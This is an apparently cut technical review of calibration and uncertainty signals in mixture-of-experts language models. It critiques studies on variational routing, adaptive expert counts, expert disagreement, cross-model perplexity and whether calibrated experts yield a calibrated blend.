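To answer a question, the model draws 35 sets of scores, turns each into weights with a softmax, averages the weights and then selects the top $k$ experts. The averaging can change the selection. In the toy layer from the first section, experts A, B, C and D score 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, so A and B run. Suppose C's score is uncertain and comes out as 0.4 in half the draws and 2.4 in the other half. Its average is still 1.4, but the averaged weights are now 0.43 for A, 0.26 for B, 0.29 for C and 0.02 for D, so C replaces B. The high draws raise C's weight more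 than the low draws reduce it, so averaging the weights favours experts with uncertain scores.

Averaging over the 35 draws before selecting experts also keeps computation low. If each draw selected its own experts, a single token might need far more than $k$ of them. Li and Wicker acknowledge that their shortcut is a biased approximation to averaging over the selections themselves.

Their other version learns a single temperature $T(x)$ for each token. It divides the original scores by $T(x)$, applies the softmax and draws $k$ experts at random according to the resulting weights. A high temperature evens out the weights, so the selection becomes more random. Training adds a penalty of $-\log T(x)$, which pushes the temperature up unless that makes the answers worse. This version needs only one draw, but the temperature cannot show which expert's score is uncertain.

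### Better calibration on familiar questions

Li and Wicker tested both versions on three open models: IBM's Granite 3.1 (which runs 8 of 40 experts per layer), Qwen1.5-MoE (4 of 60) and DeepSeekMoE (6 of 64). They first fine-tuned each model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Then they froze the model and trained only the added networks, in the ten layers whose routing was most sensitive to noise. They chose the settings on Granite and reused them for the other two models.

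The version with the full covariance matrix calibrated best overall. The table shows its results on OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions). The researchers trained and tested separately on each set.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, variational | ECE, original | ECE, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | OpenBookQA | 74.6% | 74.0% | 0.252 | 0.015 |
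| Qwen | OpenBookQA | 80.4% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek | OpenBookQA | 80.2% | 80.0% | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Granite | MedMCQA | 55.0% | 49.4% | 0.183 | 0.022 |
| Qwen | MedMCQA | 54.2% | 49.0% | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek | MedMCQA | 58.2% | 56.2% | 0.212 | 0.038 |

On OpenBookQA, calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. Granite lost 0.6 points, or three of the 500 test questions. On the medical questions, however, Granite and Qwen each lost more than five points, so Li and Wicker's claim that the method improves calibration without degrading accuracy doesn't hold there.

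The original Granite's calibration was also easy to improve. Its accuracy and ECE on OpenBookQA add up to 0.998, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was almost 100%, yet it got a quarter of the questions wrong. Almost anything that lowered its confidence would have helped. Dropout, a much simpler method that randomly switches off parts of the router's input and averages the results, reduced the ECE to 0.037.

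The study omits the obvious comparison, ordinary temperature scaling of the output, which leaves every answer unchanged. Its "Temp-Scale" baseline instead applies a fixed temperature to the router and draws the experts at random. This baseline reduced Granite's ECE to 0.107 and its accuracy to 71.6%. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement requires uncertain routing and how much a single temperature applied to the output could achieve.

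The variational routers also received extra training, with early stopping based on a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The study did not include a router that learned the shift $\delta$ but no variance, which would have shown how much this training contributed. The full results also contain at least one error. For the original DeepSeek model on MedMCQA, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin is given as 1.462, but such a gap cannot exceed 1.

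### Stability and cost

Li and Wicker also measured how much the selection of experts changes when they add random noise to a layer's input. They divided the number of experts selected both with and without noise by the number selected in either case. With a moderate amount of noise, this ratio rose from 0.650 to 0.886 for Granite, so about 7.5 of the 8 selected experts stayed the same instead of 6.3. The gains were smaller for Qwen (0.614 to 0.672) and DeepSeek (0.712 to 0.758). With twice as much noise, Granite's ratio rose from 0.422 to 0.702.

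In their abstract, Li and Wicker report a 38% improvement in stability. That matches the figures for Granite in Li's earlier master's thesis, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, where the ratio rose from 0.650 to 0.897. At the same noise level, the improvement was about 9% for Qwen and 6% for DeepSeek.

The noise is also large, at about a fifth of the average length of a token's representation. Its standard deviation is only 0.5% of that length, but it applies to each of Granite's 1,536 coordinates separately. The original router's sensitivity to it is therefore less surprising than the researchers suggest.

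Stability could even be a disadvantage for TEE. A stable router selects similar experts for similar inputs, but border cases need different experts despite their similarity. The test cannot show which effect would matter more, because random noise does not resemble the difference between two kinds of net.

The full-covariance router adds about 1.1% to Granite's computation and 1.2% to its memory use while running. The temperature router adds about 0.7% to each. The "less than 1%" in the abstract therefore applies to the lighter versions. The covariance table grows with the square of the number of experts. It requires 820 numbers per token in a Granite layer, but would require 401,856 in a layer with 896 experts, as in Kimi K3. Newer models would need a simpler table, such as one with only the variances. Li and Wicker tested a variance-only version, and it was less well calibrated than the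 full table on every dataset. On MedMCQA, for instance, Qwen's ECE was 0.097 with the variances alone and 0.030 with the full table.

The choice of layers has a large effect on calibration. ECE was 0.242 with the added networks in Granite's first ten layers, barely below the original. It was 0.104 with them in the last ten layers and 0.015 with them in the ten layers most sensitive to noise. Li warns in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* that other models may not have such a clear group of sensitive layers.

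### Far domains and near domains

To test the warning signal, Li and Wicker trained the added networks on OpenBookQA alone and then gave the models questions from four other sources. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions and represent a small change of domain. MedMCQA and the professional law questions from MMLU represent a large one. The researchers read the signal at the last token before the answer and averaged it over the ten modified layers. The table gives the AUROC for telling each set apart from OpenBookQA, using the routing entropy of the original model and the sum of the learned variances in the full-covariance version:

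| Model | Signal | ARC-Easy (near) | ARC-Challenge (near) | Medicine (far) | Law (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Routing entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Granite | Learned variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | Routing entropy | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.704 | 0.721 |
| Qwen | Learned variance | 0.631 | 0.729 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| DeepSeek | Routing entropy | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.665 | 0.671 |
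| DeepSeek | Learned variance | 0.589 | 0.690 | 0.828 | 0.823 |

In all three models, the learned variance is much better than routing entropy at detecting inputs from medicine and law. It is moderately better on ARC-Challenge and slightly worse on ARC-Easy.

An AUROC of 0.61 would be of little practical use. With a threshold that flags 10% of familiar questions, Granite's learned variance would flag about 56% of the medical questions, 31% of ARC-Challenge and 19% of ARC-Easy. These estimates assume that the signal follows a bell curve of the same width for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

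The learned variance may have an advantage because the added network uses the token's whole representation, whereas entropy depends only on differences between the routing scores. This seems more likely than Li and Wicker's explanation, which partly credits correlations between experts. Correlations can't contribute directly to their signal, because it is the trace of a covariance matrix, which adds up the variances and ignores the correlations. They might still have helped indirectly by changing what the network learned, but the version without them scored almost as well on Granite, with 0.835 on medicine and 0.824 on law.

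The weak results on near domains fit the concern that routing uncertainty misses inputs that look familiar. However, neither ARC set consists of border cases, where familiar knowledge gives the wrong answer. OpenBookQA and ARC both ask about school science, so much of the knowledge that answers one also answers the other. If a model can answer the ARC questions well, not flagging them may be correct. The medicine and law questions don't test border cases either, because they differ from elementary science in vocabulary as well as in substance. MMLU's law questions also tend to be long descriptions of cases, so their length alone might help to identify them.

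The two ARC sets both contain school science questions and differ mainly in difficulty, so the rise from 0.609 to 0.709 may mean that the signal responds to hard questions as well as to unfamiliar subjects. A warning about difficulty is useful for many purposes, but it may miss the errors that TEE predicts, which occur on questions that the model processes as if they were easy.

The study also doesn't show whether the model's confidence drops when it should. The appendices report how well each signal detects the shifted questions, but not the accuracy or ECE of the model's answers to them. The ECE of 0.015 was measured on questions from the same dataset the router trained on, and the models that were well calibrated on medical questions had also trained on medical questions. So a router could be well calibrated in these tests and still be confidently wrong on a new subject.

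### The final answer already contains much of the warning

The paper compares the learned variance only with other signals from the router. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li had also tested the entropy of the model's final output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Any language model provides this without a change to its routing. The results for Granite on the same four sets were:

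| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy, original model | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 0.783 |
| Output entropy, full-covariance router | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| Learned variance, full-covariance router | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |

The original model's output entropy is a much stronger baseline than its routing entropy. The learned variance beats it by 0.08 on medicine, 0.05 on law and 0.02 on ARC-Challenge, but does not beat it on ARC-Easy. Output entropy therefore provides most of the apparent improvement on ARC-Challenge, from 0.633 to 0.709, without a new router.

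Within the modified model, output entropy also scores slightly higher than the learned variance on all four sets. The differences are too small to show that entropy is better, but they give an operator no reason to prefer the router's variance. These figures don't support Li and Wicker's conclusion that the router's variance is superior to standard predictive entropy. Uncertain routing seems to help mainly by making the final probabilities more informative. Combining the two signals might work better still if they fail on different questions, but neither study tried it.

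The results for the temperature router are harder to interpret because the thesis and the later paper report different figures. In the thesis, its routing entropy detected the medical questions with an AUROC of 0.683, about the same as the original router. The paper reports 0.834 for the same method, model and questions. For law, the AUROC is 0.672 in the thesis and 0.824 in the paper. The paper computes the entropy after dividing the scores by the learned temperature, which may explain the difference. But the temperature itself hardly distinguishes medicine from elementary science, with an AUROC of 0.512 in both works.

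Li attributes this to a training collapse in which the network learns to predict a low temperature for every input. Random selection then becomes nearly the same as ordinary top-k routing. Li and Wicker still list this instability as a limitation, so the learned variance is the better-supported of the two signals.

### Running more experts when the router is unsure

Routing uncertainty can also determine how many experts run. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, tested this by adding 16 LoRA experts (small trainable additions to a frozen model) to each adapted part of two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their method, CARE, runs the experts in descending order of weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, CARE runs two experts if the weights are 0.45, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.02, and three if they are flatter,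 at 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. It runs up to two more if the selected experts' outputs disagree.

CARE reached 53.7% accuracy with an average of four experts per token, compared with 52.8% when every token used exactly four. On a harder, shifted set of questions, it reached 53.1%, compared with 50.3% for the fixed number of experts. To detect the shifted questions, Saliencro and colleagues averaged routing entropy and disagreement between experts, which gave an AUROC of 0.668. Routing entropy in an existing method gave 0.651, and the highest answer probability gave 0.640. CARE did not improve calibration, with an ECE of 0.186 compared with 0.175 for the fixed number of experts.

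Routing entropy contributed almost nothing to the better detection. With CARE's routing, entropy alone scored 0.640, while disagreement alone and the average of the two both scored 0.668. Saliencro and colleagues describe the test questions, which differ from Li and Wicker's, as a "harder-and-flatter" shift within the same domain, so the test again measures difficulty more than a change of subject. If "flatter" means they chose inputs with flatter routing weights, the test would also favour signals that measure flatness.

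A more serious concern is that in the accuracy tables, one existing fine-tuning method, DoRA, beats another, LoRA, by exactly 0.6 points on all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Separately trained models would almost never produce identical gaps, so the baseline figures may not be independent measurements. These tables don't contain the detection scores, but the study as a whole is weak evidence until another team repeats it.

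Even if the results hold up, CARE would probably not help with confident misrouting. It runs extra experts when the routing weights are flat, but TEE predicts that the router will weight the wrong experts heavily in a border case. CARE would therefore run fewer experts on the fishing question than on an ordinary ambiguous one, unless the selected experts disagreed.

### Can any router signal catch a border case?

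Mars expects distance-based detectors to miss border cases because these lie close to the wrong domain. The failure should be worst for near-domain inputs, which look ordinary because they fall in dense regions of the model's representations. Mars argues that perplexity has a similar weakness, since a fluent answer from the wrong domain consists of predictable words, and that calibration-based filters do too, since experts stay confident outside their domains.

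The results above agree with part of this argument. In all three models, both the old and new signals detected far domains much better than near ones. But entropy and learned variance don't measure distance, and the near-domain questions were not look-alikes with a different causal structure. The experiments don't show that detection fails on border cases, or that the models answered near-domain questions with unwarranted confidence.

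A stronger reason to doubt these signals is that the original scores, the learned variance and the learned temperature all depend only on the token's representation $x$. If earlier layers represent the trawl net as a computer network, the router's uncertainty will usually be nearly the same as for a real networking question. Better training of the added network cannot fix this, because its input no longer distinguishes the two meanings.

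This limit may not apply equally to every layer. Earlier layers might represent both meanings of "net" even if later ones represent only the wrong one. Averaging over ten layers, as Li and Wicker do, could dilute a signal that appears in only one or two. Reading the signal only at the last token could also miss uncertainty at the ambiguous word. Variational Routing was tested only on questions with one-letter answers, so the tests don't show how the signal would behave while a model writes a paragraph about throughput.

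Mars recommends measuring how far an input lies from each expert's training data as one way to find coverage gaps, despite the objection to distance. Mars accepts that distance alone is not enough and proposes combining it with disagreement between experts. The results for medicine and law give some indirect support for using distance, since those subjects were absent from the router's training and the learned variance rose on them. But the experts were originally trained on far more text, so a subject that is new to the added network may not be new to them.

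Mars proposes judging calibrated experts against an ideal system, in which an expert's output entropy rises in proportion to the input's distance from the expert's training domain. This measure conflicts with the argument about border cases. If border cases lie close to the wrong domain, that domain's expert would have low entropy on them in the ideal system and would answer them confidently. Comparing entropy with whether the expert's answer is right would avoid this problem, but it requires border cases with known answers.

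## Does disagreement between experts reveal an error?

The router's uncertainty signals all depend on one representation of the token, so they can miss a border case that earlier layers have encoded incorrectly. Comparing the outputs of several experts might provide another check. Disagreement between separately trained models exposes many confident errors, but disagreement between the experts of a single MoE layer has so far been a weak and inconsistent signal.

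Mars proposes running several experts with similar routing scores and treating divergent outputs as a sign of a border case. For the fishing question, an expert on computer networks might produce text about throughput while an expert on fishing gear produces text about mesh strength. Most MoE models already run several experts per token, but they add up the outputs without comparing them. Mars compares only experts with similar scores. If all the scores are low, or one is far above the rest, Mars attributes any divergence to general uncertainty or noise in the routing.

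If the proposal is right, disagreement should be more common on inputs that human experts identify as borderline cases, and the answers the system still gives should be more accurate than those from a single expert. Mars reports no test of either prediction.

### Different vectors need not mean different answers

Disagreement between experts is hard to detect in practice because each expert in a language model outputs a vector, not an answer. In the toy layer from the first section, expert A outputs (4, 0) and expert B outputs (0, 2). These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0, but that doesn't mean the experts disagree. Training adjusted A and B to work as a sum, so one might push the next word towards a noun and the other towards a plural, and the model needs both.

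Lv and colleagues point out that a set of perpendicular vectors isn't difficult to find in a space with many dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, for example, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Some developers also train experts to produce perpendicular outputs. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) describes a loss that penalises overlap between the outputs of experts selected for the same token. A detector that compared output vectors would find "disagreement" in such a model on almost every input.

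An operator could instead turn each expert's output into a separate prediction. Allingham and colleagues tried this with image classifiers by not summing the experts' outputs in the last MoE layer. The resulting predictions were nearly the same. Their KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.032 with two experts, 0.011 with four and 0.005 with eight. Averaging the predictions also gave slightly more errors than the ordinary model (17.2% against 16.8% with two experts). The predictions probably had too much in common, since they shared every earlier layer and differed only in one expert's contribution.

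The same researchers got more varied predictions from a design called E³, which divides the experts into separate groups, gives each group its own router and passes a separate copy of the representation through each group. With two groups, the divergence was 0.198 and ECE was 0.013, compared with an ECE of 0.034 for an ordinary MoE model running the same number of experts. When the groups shared 16 of the 32 experts, the divergence dropped to 0.077 and ECE rose to 0.030.

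E³ was less consistent at detecting unfamiliar images, and its smaller versions were worse at it than ordinary MoE models. It seemed to perform better when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, which is encouraging for border cases. But E³ averages its predictions, so the experiment didn't test whether disagreement between experts can warn of an error.

### Variance within and between experts

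When every expert is a whole predictor, there is a standard way to separate disagreement from the experts' own uncertainty. Suppose expert $i$ predicts a number with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and has gate weight $g_i$. The mixture's mean is $\bar\mu = \sum_i g_i \mu_i$, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\sum_i g_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{within experts}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between experts}}$$

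Here is the split for two experts that each have a variance of 4:

| Predictions | Gate weights | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 14 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 and 14 | 0.95, 0.05 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Each expert's confidence is the same in all three rows, so only the between-expert term shows the conflict in the second. In the third row, the predictions are just as far apart, but the term is much smaller because the weights are one-sided. TEE predicts this kind of weighting when a router confidently selects the wrong expert. Ignoring the weights would restore the signal, but Mars's condition about similar scores would then rule it out as noise.

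For a choice between words or labels, entropy splits in the same way:

$$H(\bar p) = \sum_i g_i H(p_i) + \sum_i g_i D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Here $p_i$ is expert $i$'s prediction and $\bar p$ is the weighted average. The last term, the mutual information, measures disagreement. With two equally weighted experts and two possible answers, the total is 0.33 and the disagreement term is zero if both experts give 90% to the same answer. If each gives 90% to a different answer, the total is 0.69, of which 0.37 is disagreement.

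Neither formula uses the correct answer. If both experts predict 10 and the truth is 30, the between-expert variance is still zero. The formulas also require a weighted average of predictions. An MoE layer averages vectors that later layers transform, so the split doesn't apply to it.

### Specialists that make whole predictions

Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, tested disagreement between two complete networks that each label every pixel of a traffic scene. They trained one network on urban scenes and the other on highway scenes, then trained a gate to weight the two predictions. They tested the mixture on other urban and highway scenes and on "ambiguous" scenes of a kind absent from training.

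On all but one measure, the mixtures were better calibrated on the ambiguous scenes than either a single network trained on both kinds of road or a plain average of the two experts. The best uncertainty estimate was the entropy of the mixture's final prediction. Mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance, the average squared gap between each expert's probability and the mixture's, was consistently the worst. This is partly because the variance of two equally weighted experts cannot exceed 0.25, however strongly they disagree, which makes it a poor estimate of the chance of error.

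On images distorted by noise, blur and other effects, expert variance was the mixture's best signal for separating accurate parts of an image from inaccurate ones. But this result depends on the threshold above which variance counts as "uncertain". Across all thresholds, expert variance had the lowest combined score of any method, 71.9%, while mutual information had the highest, 93.2%. The gate's entropy was little help because it was almost the same on familiar and ambiguous scenes.

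This experiment is close to Mars's picture, with two specialists in known domains and inputs that may fall between them. However, what each specialist learned is still true between the domains, since a tree beside a highway is still a tree. Specialisation may also matter. In a second test, where the experts trained on the same images and did not specialise, going from two experts to ten reduced the ECE of expert variance only from 0.047 to 0.040. The entropy of the final prediction had an ECE of 0.019 in both cases.

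*Calibrated Knowledge Aggregation in Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts for Continual VQA* (ICML 2026) applies the idea to questions about images. The system learns new tasks over time and combines the answers of several task specialists, so that agreement raises its confidence and disagreement lowers it. The researchers report better accuracy, less forgetting and better calibration on several benchmarks. The method works because tasks overlap, so a specialist in one kind of question can often help with another. TEE concerns overlap that misleads, and if the same words misled two specialists, their agreement would raise the system's confidence in a wrong answer.

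### Expert similarity inside language models

The most direct test in language models comes from Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. They recorded the output $e_i$ of every selected expert in OLMoE and in Gemma 4, an open model from Google that runs 8 of 128 experts per layer plus a shared one. They then calculated a weighted similarity for each token and layer:

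$$\phi = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} g_i\, g_j \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A separate language model marked the false parts of each answer. The table gives three detectors' AUROCs for identifying false answers and false tokens, averaged over five sets of questions. InnerExpert, the researchers' full detector, combines expert similarity with other signals.

| Signal | OLMoE, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma 4, answers | Gemma 4, tokens |
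|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.442 | 0.717 | 0.437 |
| Output entropy | 0.381 | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.541 |
| InnerExpert | 0.882 | 0.736 | 0.912 | 0.753 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that a signal points the wrong way, and reversing the signal would raise an AUROC of 0.397 to 0.603. For whole answers, expert similarity therefore points in opposite directions in the two models. For tokens, it points the same way in both, but its AUROC would be only about 0.56 even if it were reversed. An operator would need to find out which way it points in a given model before using it alone.

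The formula may be part of the problem, because it includes each expert's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Suppose eight experts have perpendicular outputs. With equal weights, $\phi$ is 0.125. If one expert has 65% of the weight and the others have 5% each, $\phi$ rises to 0.44, although the outputs are no more alike. The score therefore depends on how concentrated the routing is as well as how much the experts disagree.

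InnerExpert performs much better, but it also uses routing entropy, patterns of expert use and signals available in any language model. Fonseca and colleagues tested each signal alone, which doesn't show how much worse the detector would be without expert similarity. HaluNet, a detector that uses no expert signals, scored 0.851 on OLMoE's answers and 0.901 on Gemma 4's. Signals from inside the MoE layers therefore seem to add little when judging whole answers. They do help locate the false words, which HaluNet can't do, but recording them all makes generating an answer take about 2.5 times as long.

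One result does support Mars's argument that perplexity misses fluent errors. Perplexity had an AUROC of just 0.172 on OLMoE's answers, because the words in false answers were usually more predictable than those in true ones. Length could explain some of this, since longer answers may be both more predictable and more likely to contain a false statement.

### A second model as a check

Disagreement is more informative when it comes from a separately trained model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model process that answer without writing its own. They measured how improbable the answer's $T$ tokens were under the second model's probabilities, $p_v$:

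$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to the two tokens of an answer, this cross-model perplexity (CMP) is 10. If it assigns 0.9 to both, CMP is about 1.1.

On MMLU, CMP detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In one pair of models, average CMP was 154 times higher when only the first model was wrong than when both were right, while the first model's entropy hardly changed and so missed these confident errors. CMP's advantage was smaller on school maths (0.62 against 0.58), and entropy did slightly better on trivia questions without a reference text (0.78 against 0.75).

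The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so some of the signal could reflect its better knowledge. On MMLU, however, the size of the accuracy gap did not predict how well CMP worked, and some of the best results came from pairs of models of similar size but from different families.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its measure compares the similarity of answers from different models with the similarity of repeated answers from one model. Models disagreed more on wrong answers precisely when repeated answers from one model showed little uncertainty. Adding this measure to the usual consistency check improved decisions about which questions to decline.

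### When every candidate makes the same mistake

Comparing two models does not reveal an error that both make. One pair of models that Gorbett and Jana tested had nearly the same accuracy on trivia questions. For that pair, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the first model's own entropy.

Shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so agreement may become less reassuring as models improve.

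Numerical estimates show how little extra information more models can add. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), estimates of the same quantity by different models had errors with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.591. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent estimates is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 30 estimates, this gives just 1.65. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families, so choosing models from different developers would not necessarily have helped.

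Mars objects to ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, because TEE errors are "systematic rather than independent". Misrouted experts can therefore reach a confident consensus on a wrong answer. Yet the paper's main remedy for misrouting relies on experts disagreeing.

Part of the tension disappears because a majority vote is right only if the most popular answer is right, whereas an alarm needs just one dissenter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. At least one model therefore dissented on about nine-tenths of the vote's errors (14.1 of 15.7 percentage points). An alarm triggered by any dissent would also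 go off on many correct answers, since one mistaken model among the 15 is enough.

The rest of the tension depends on which experts the system compares. Disagreement can expose TEE only if the candidates come from different domains. For the fishing question, there are four possibilities:

| Experts available | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Networking and fishing, with similar scores | Conflicting answers, which raise the alarm |
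| Two networking experts, with similar scores | The same wrong answer and no alarm |
| Networking far ahead of fishing | No valid comparison under Mars's condition |
| No fishing expert | Wrong answers that may conflict or agree |

The method catches the first case and some instances of the last, where no answer is right and an alarm should lead the system to decline. It misses the middle two, which are the most typical of TEE, in which shared vocabulary makes the router strongly favour the wrong domain.

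Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a text's subject predicts little about which experts it activates, so it is also hard to ensure that candidates in an ordinary language model come from different domains. The experts in a layer all receive the same representation, so if earlier layers have encoded the wrong sense of "net", even an expert that specialises in fishing starts from the wrong meaning.

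Models such as FlexOlmo allow a better test because each expert has a known subject and can produce a whole answer on its own. An operator could compare those answers directly, regardless of the routing scores. But the operator would have to choose which experts to compare before knowing that a question was a border case, or else run all of them.

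## Does calibrating each expert make the whole model calibrated?

If each expert's confidence were reliable, a system would have less need to compare answers. An expert on computer networks would assign low confidence to its own paragraph about throughput, and the system could treat the fishing question with care. But calibrating each expert separately is not enough, because well-calibrated experts can form a badly calibrated blend, and even a system that runs one calibrated expert per question can be confidently wrong on border cases.

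In *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) work out when calibrated experts are enough to make the whole model calibrated. Each of their experts is a complete predictor that gives a probability for every possible answer. FlexOlmo's experts fit this description because each can answer alone. The experts in an ordinary MoE layer output vectors rather than probabilities, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

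### One expert per question

If a system sends each question to either a maths expert or a history expert, and both experts are calibrated, the whole system is calibrated too. Answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, whichever expert they come from. This holds even if developers trained the system mostly on history and people use it mostly for maths.

The general condition is that accuracy, given the expert and its confidence, stays the same:

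$$P_{\text{use}}(\text{right} \mid \text{expert},\ \text{confidence}) = P_{\text{training}}(\text{right} \mid \text{expert},\ \text{confidence})$$

The model can stay calibrated when the balance between experts or between easy and hard questions changes. The questions at a given confidence level can even be of a new kind, as long as the expert gets them right as often as before.

Border cases violate this condition. Suppose the networking expert gave 90% confidence to 1,000 training questions and got 900 right. In use, it receives 200 questions about trawl nets on top of 1,000 like those in training. The trawl-net questions resemble the training questions, so the expert gives them 90% confidence too, but it gets them all wrong. Its accuracy at 90% confidence is now 900 out of 1,200, or 75%. The guarantee covers changes in how often each expert runs, not the change TEE makes to an expert's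 accuracy at a given confidence.

Adding the trawl questions to the calibration data would not be enough. The expert could then report 75% confidence on all 1,200 questions and count as calibrated, while being too cautious about computer networks and far too confident about trawl nets. If the number of trawl questions then doubled, accuracy at that confidence level would fall again, to 64%. To be safe, the expert has to give border cases a different confidence from the questions they resemble, which calibration does not require.

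### Why blending is harder

Most MoE models run several experts and combine their outputs. In the theory, the combined probability for an answer is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, $\bar p = \sum_i g_i p_i$. Many combinations of weights and probabilities give the same average, but their accuracy can differ.

Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions, and both give "yes" a probability of 70% on a large group of them. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 on half of these questions, with each expert getting the larger weight equally often, and 0.5 each on the other half. "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions with unequal weights and 50% of those with equal weights. That makes it right 70% of the time overall, so the blend, which also gives "yes" 70%, is calibrated. Each expert's average weight is 0.5 in both halves, so each expert is also calibrated when its answers count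 in proportion to its weight.

Now suppose that in use, questions with even weights become three times as common as those with lopsided ones, though no single question becomes harder. The blend's confidence is still 70%, but its accuracy falls to 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%.

The general result has the same form. Among the inputs on which the blend reports a confidence $c$, let $v_s$ be the share that comes from combination $s$ in use, and $m_s$ the accuracy of that combination. The gap between accuracy and confidence is then

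$$\text{gap} = \sum_s v_s\,(m_s - c)$$

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.1. Calibration on the training data requires only that the positive and negative terms cancel for the shares in that data. For the gap to be zero for any shares, every combination must be right exactly as often as the blend reports. This requirement is much stronger than the one for single experts, and calibrating the experts does not meet it.

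Wong and colleagues write that each expert stays calibrated during such a shift, but in this example neither expert does. Both gave 70% confidence on the same questions, so their accuracy also falls to 60%, and they remain calibrated only on the training data.

Blending can also spoil calibration when the inputs do not change. Suppose two experts always have equal weight, and each gives "yes" a probability of either 80% or 20%. They agree on 80% of questions. "Yes" is right 87.5% of the time when both give 80%, 12.5% of the time when both give 20%, and half the time when they disagree. Each expert alone is calibrated, because its 80% predictions come true in 0.8 × 87.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 80% of cases. But when both give 80%, the blend also gives 80%, although "yes" is right 87.5% of the time, because averaging does not count the experts' agreement as extra evidence.

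This follows from the paper's own definition of a calibrated expert. Let $y$ be 1 if "yes" is right and 0 otherwise. If expert $i$ is calibrated in proportion to its weight, the average of $g_i\,p_i\,(y - p_i)$ is zero. Adding this up over the experts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar p\,(y - \bar p)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i g_i\,(p_i - \bar p)^2\Bigr]$$

The left side is zero if the blend is calibrated, but the right side, which measures disagreement between the experts, is positive whenever active experts differ. Perfectly calibrated experts that ever disagree therefore cannot form a perfectly calibrated blend, with or without a shift. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's account, in which the blend starts calibrated and is most fragile where its experts disagree. Real experts are only roughly calibrated, so both problems can occur together in practice.

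Averaging alone makes the combined model underconfident, because its probabilities are less extreme than they should be. Confident errors must come from something else, such as overconfident experts or a change in the inputs.

### Calibrating experts separately in practice

Wong and colleagues tested small models with four experts. A shared network turns the input into a list of features, each expert is a single layer that turns the features into probabilities, and the router gives weight to all four experts on every input. They used three datasets:

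- CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small test images in ten classes, each labelled by about 50 people. The "hard" images are the 327 on which fewer than 70% of people chose the same label.
- PACS contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The models trained on three of these styles and faced the fourth in the test.
- CivilComments contains online comments, which the model classifies as toxic or not. The "hard" comments are the 41% that mention a demographic group, because classifiers often mistake harmless mentions for abuse.

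To calibrate the experts separately, they used MoCaE (mixture of calibrated experts), a method that other researchers had developed for object detection. It fits one temperature for each expert on held-out data and then blends the adjusted predictions with the usual weights. The table compares its ECE with that of a single classifier without a router, the ordinary MoE model, and the same MoE model with one temperature applied to the final blend:

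| Test set | Single classifier | Ordinary MoE | One temperature for the blend | One per expert (MoCaE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, all | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
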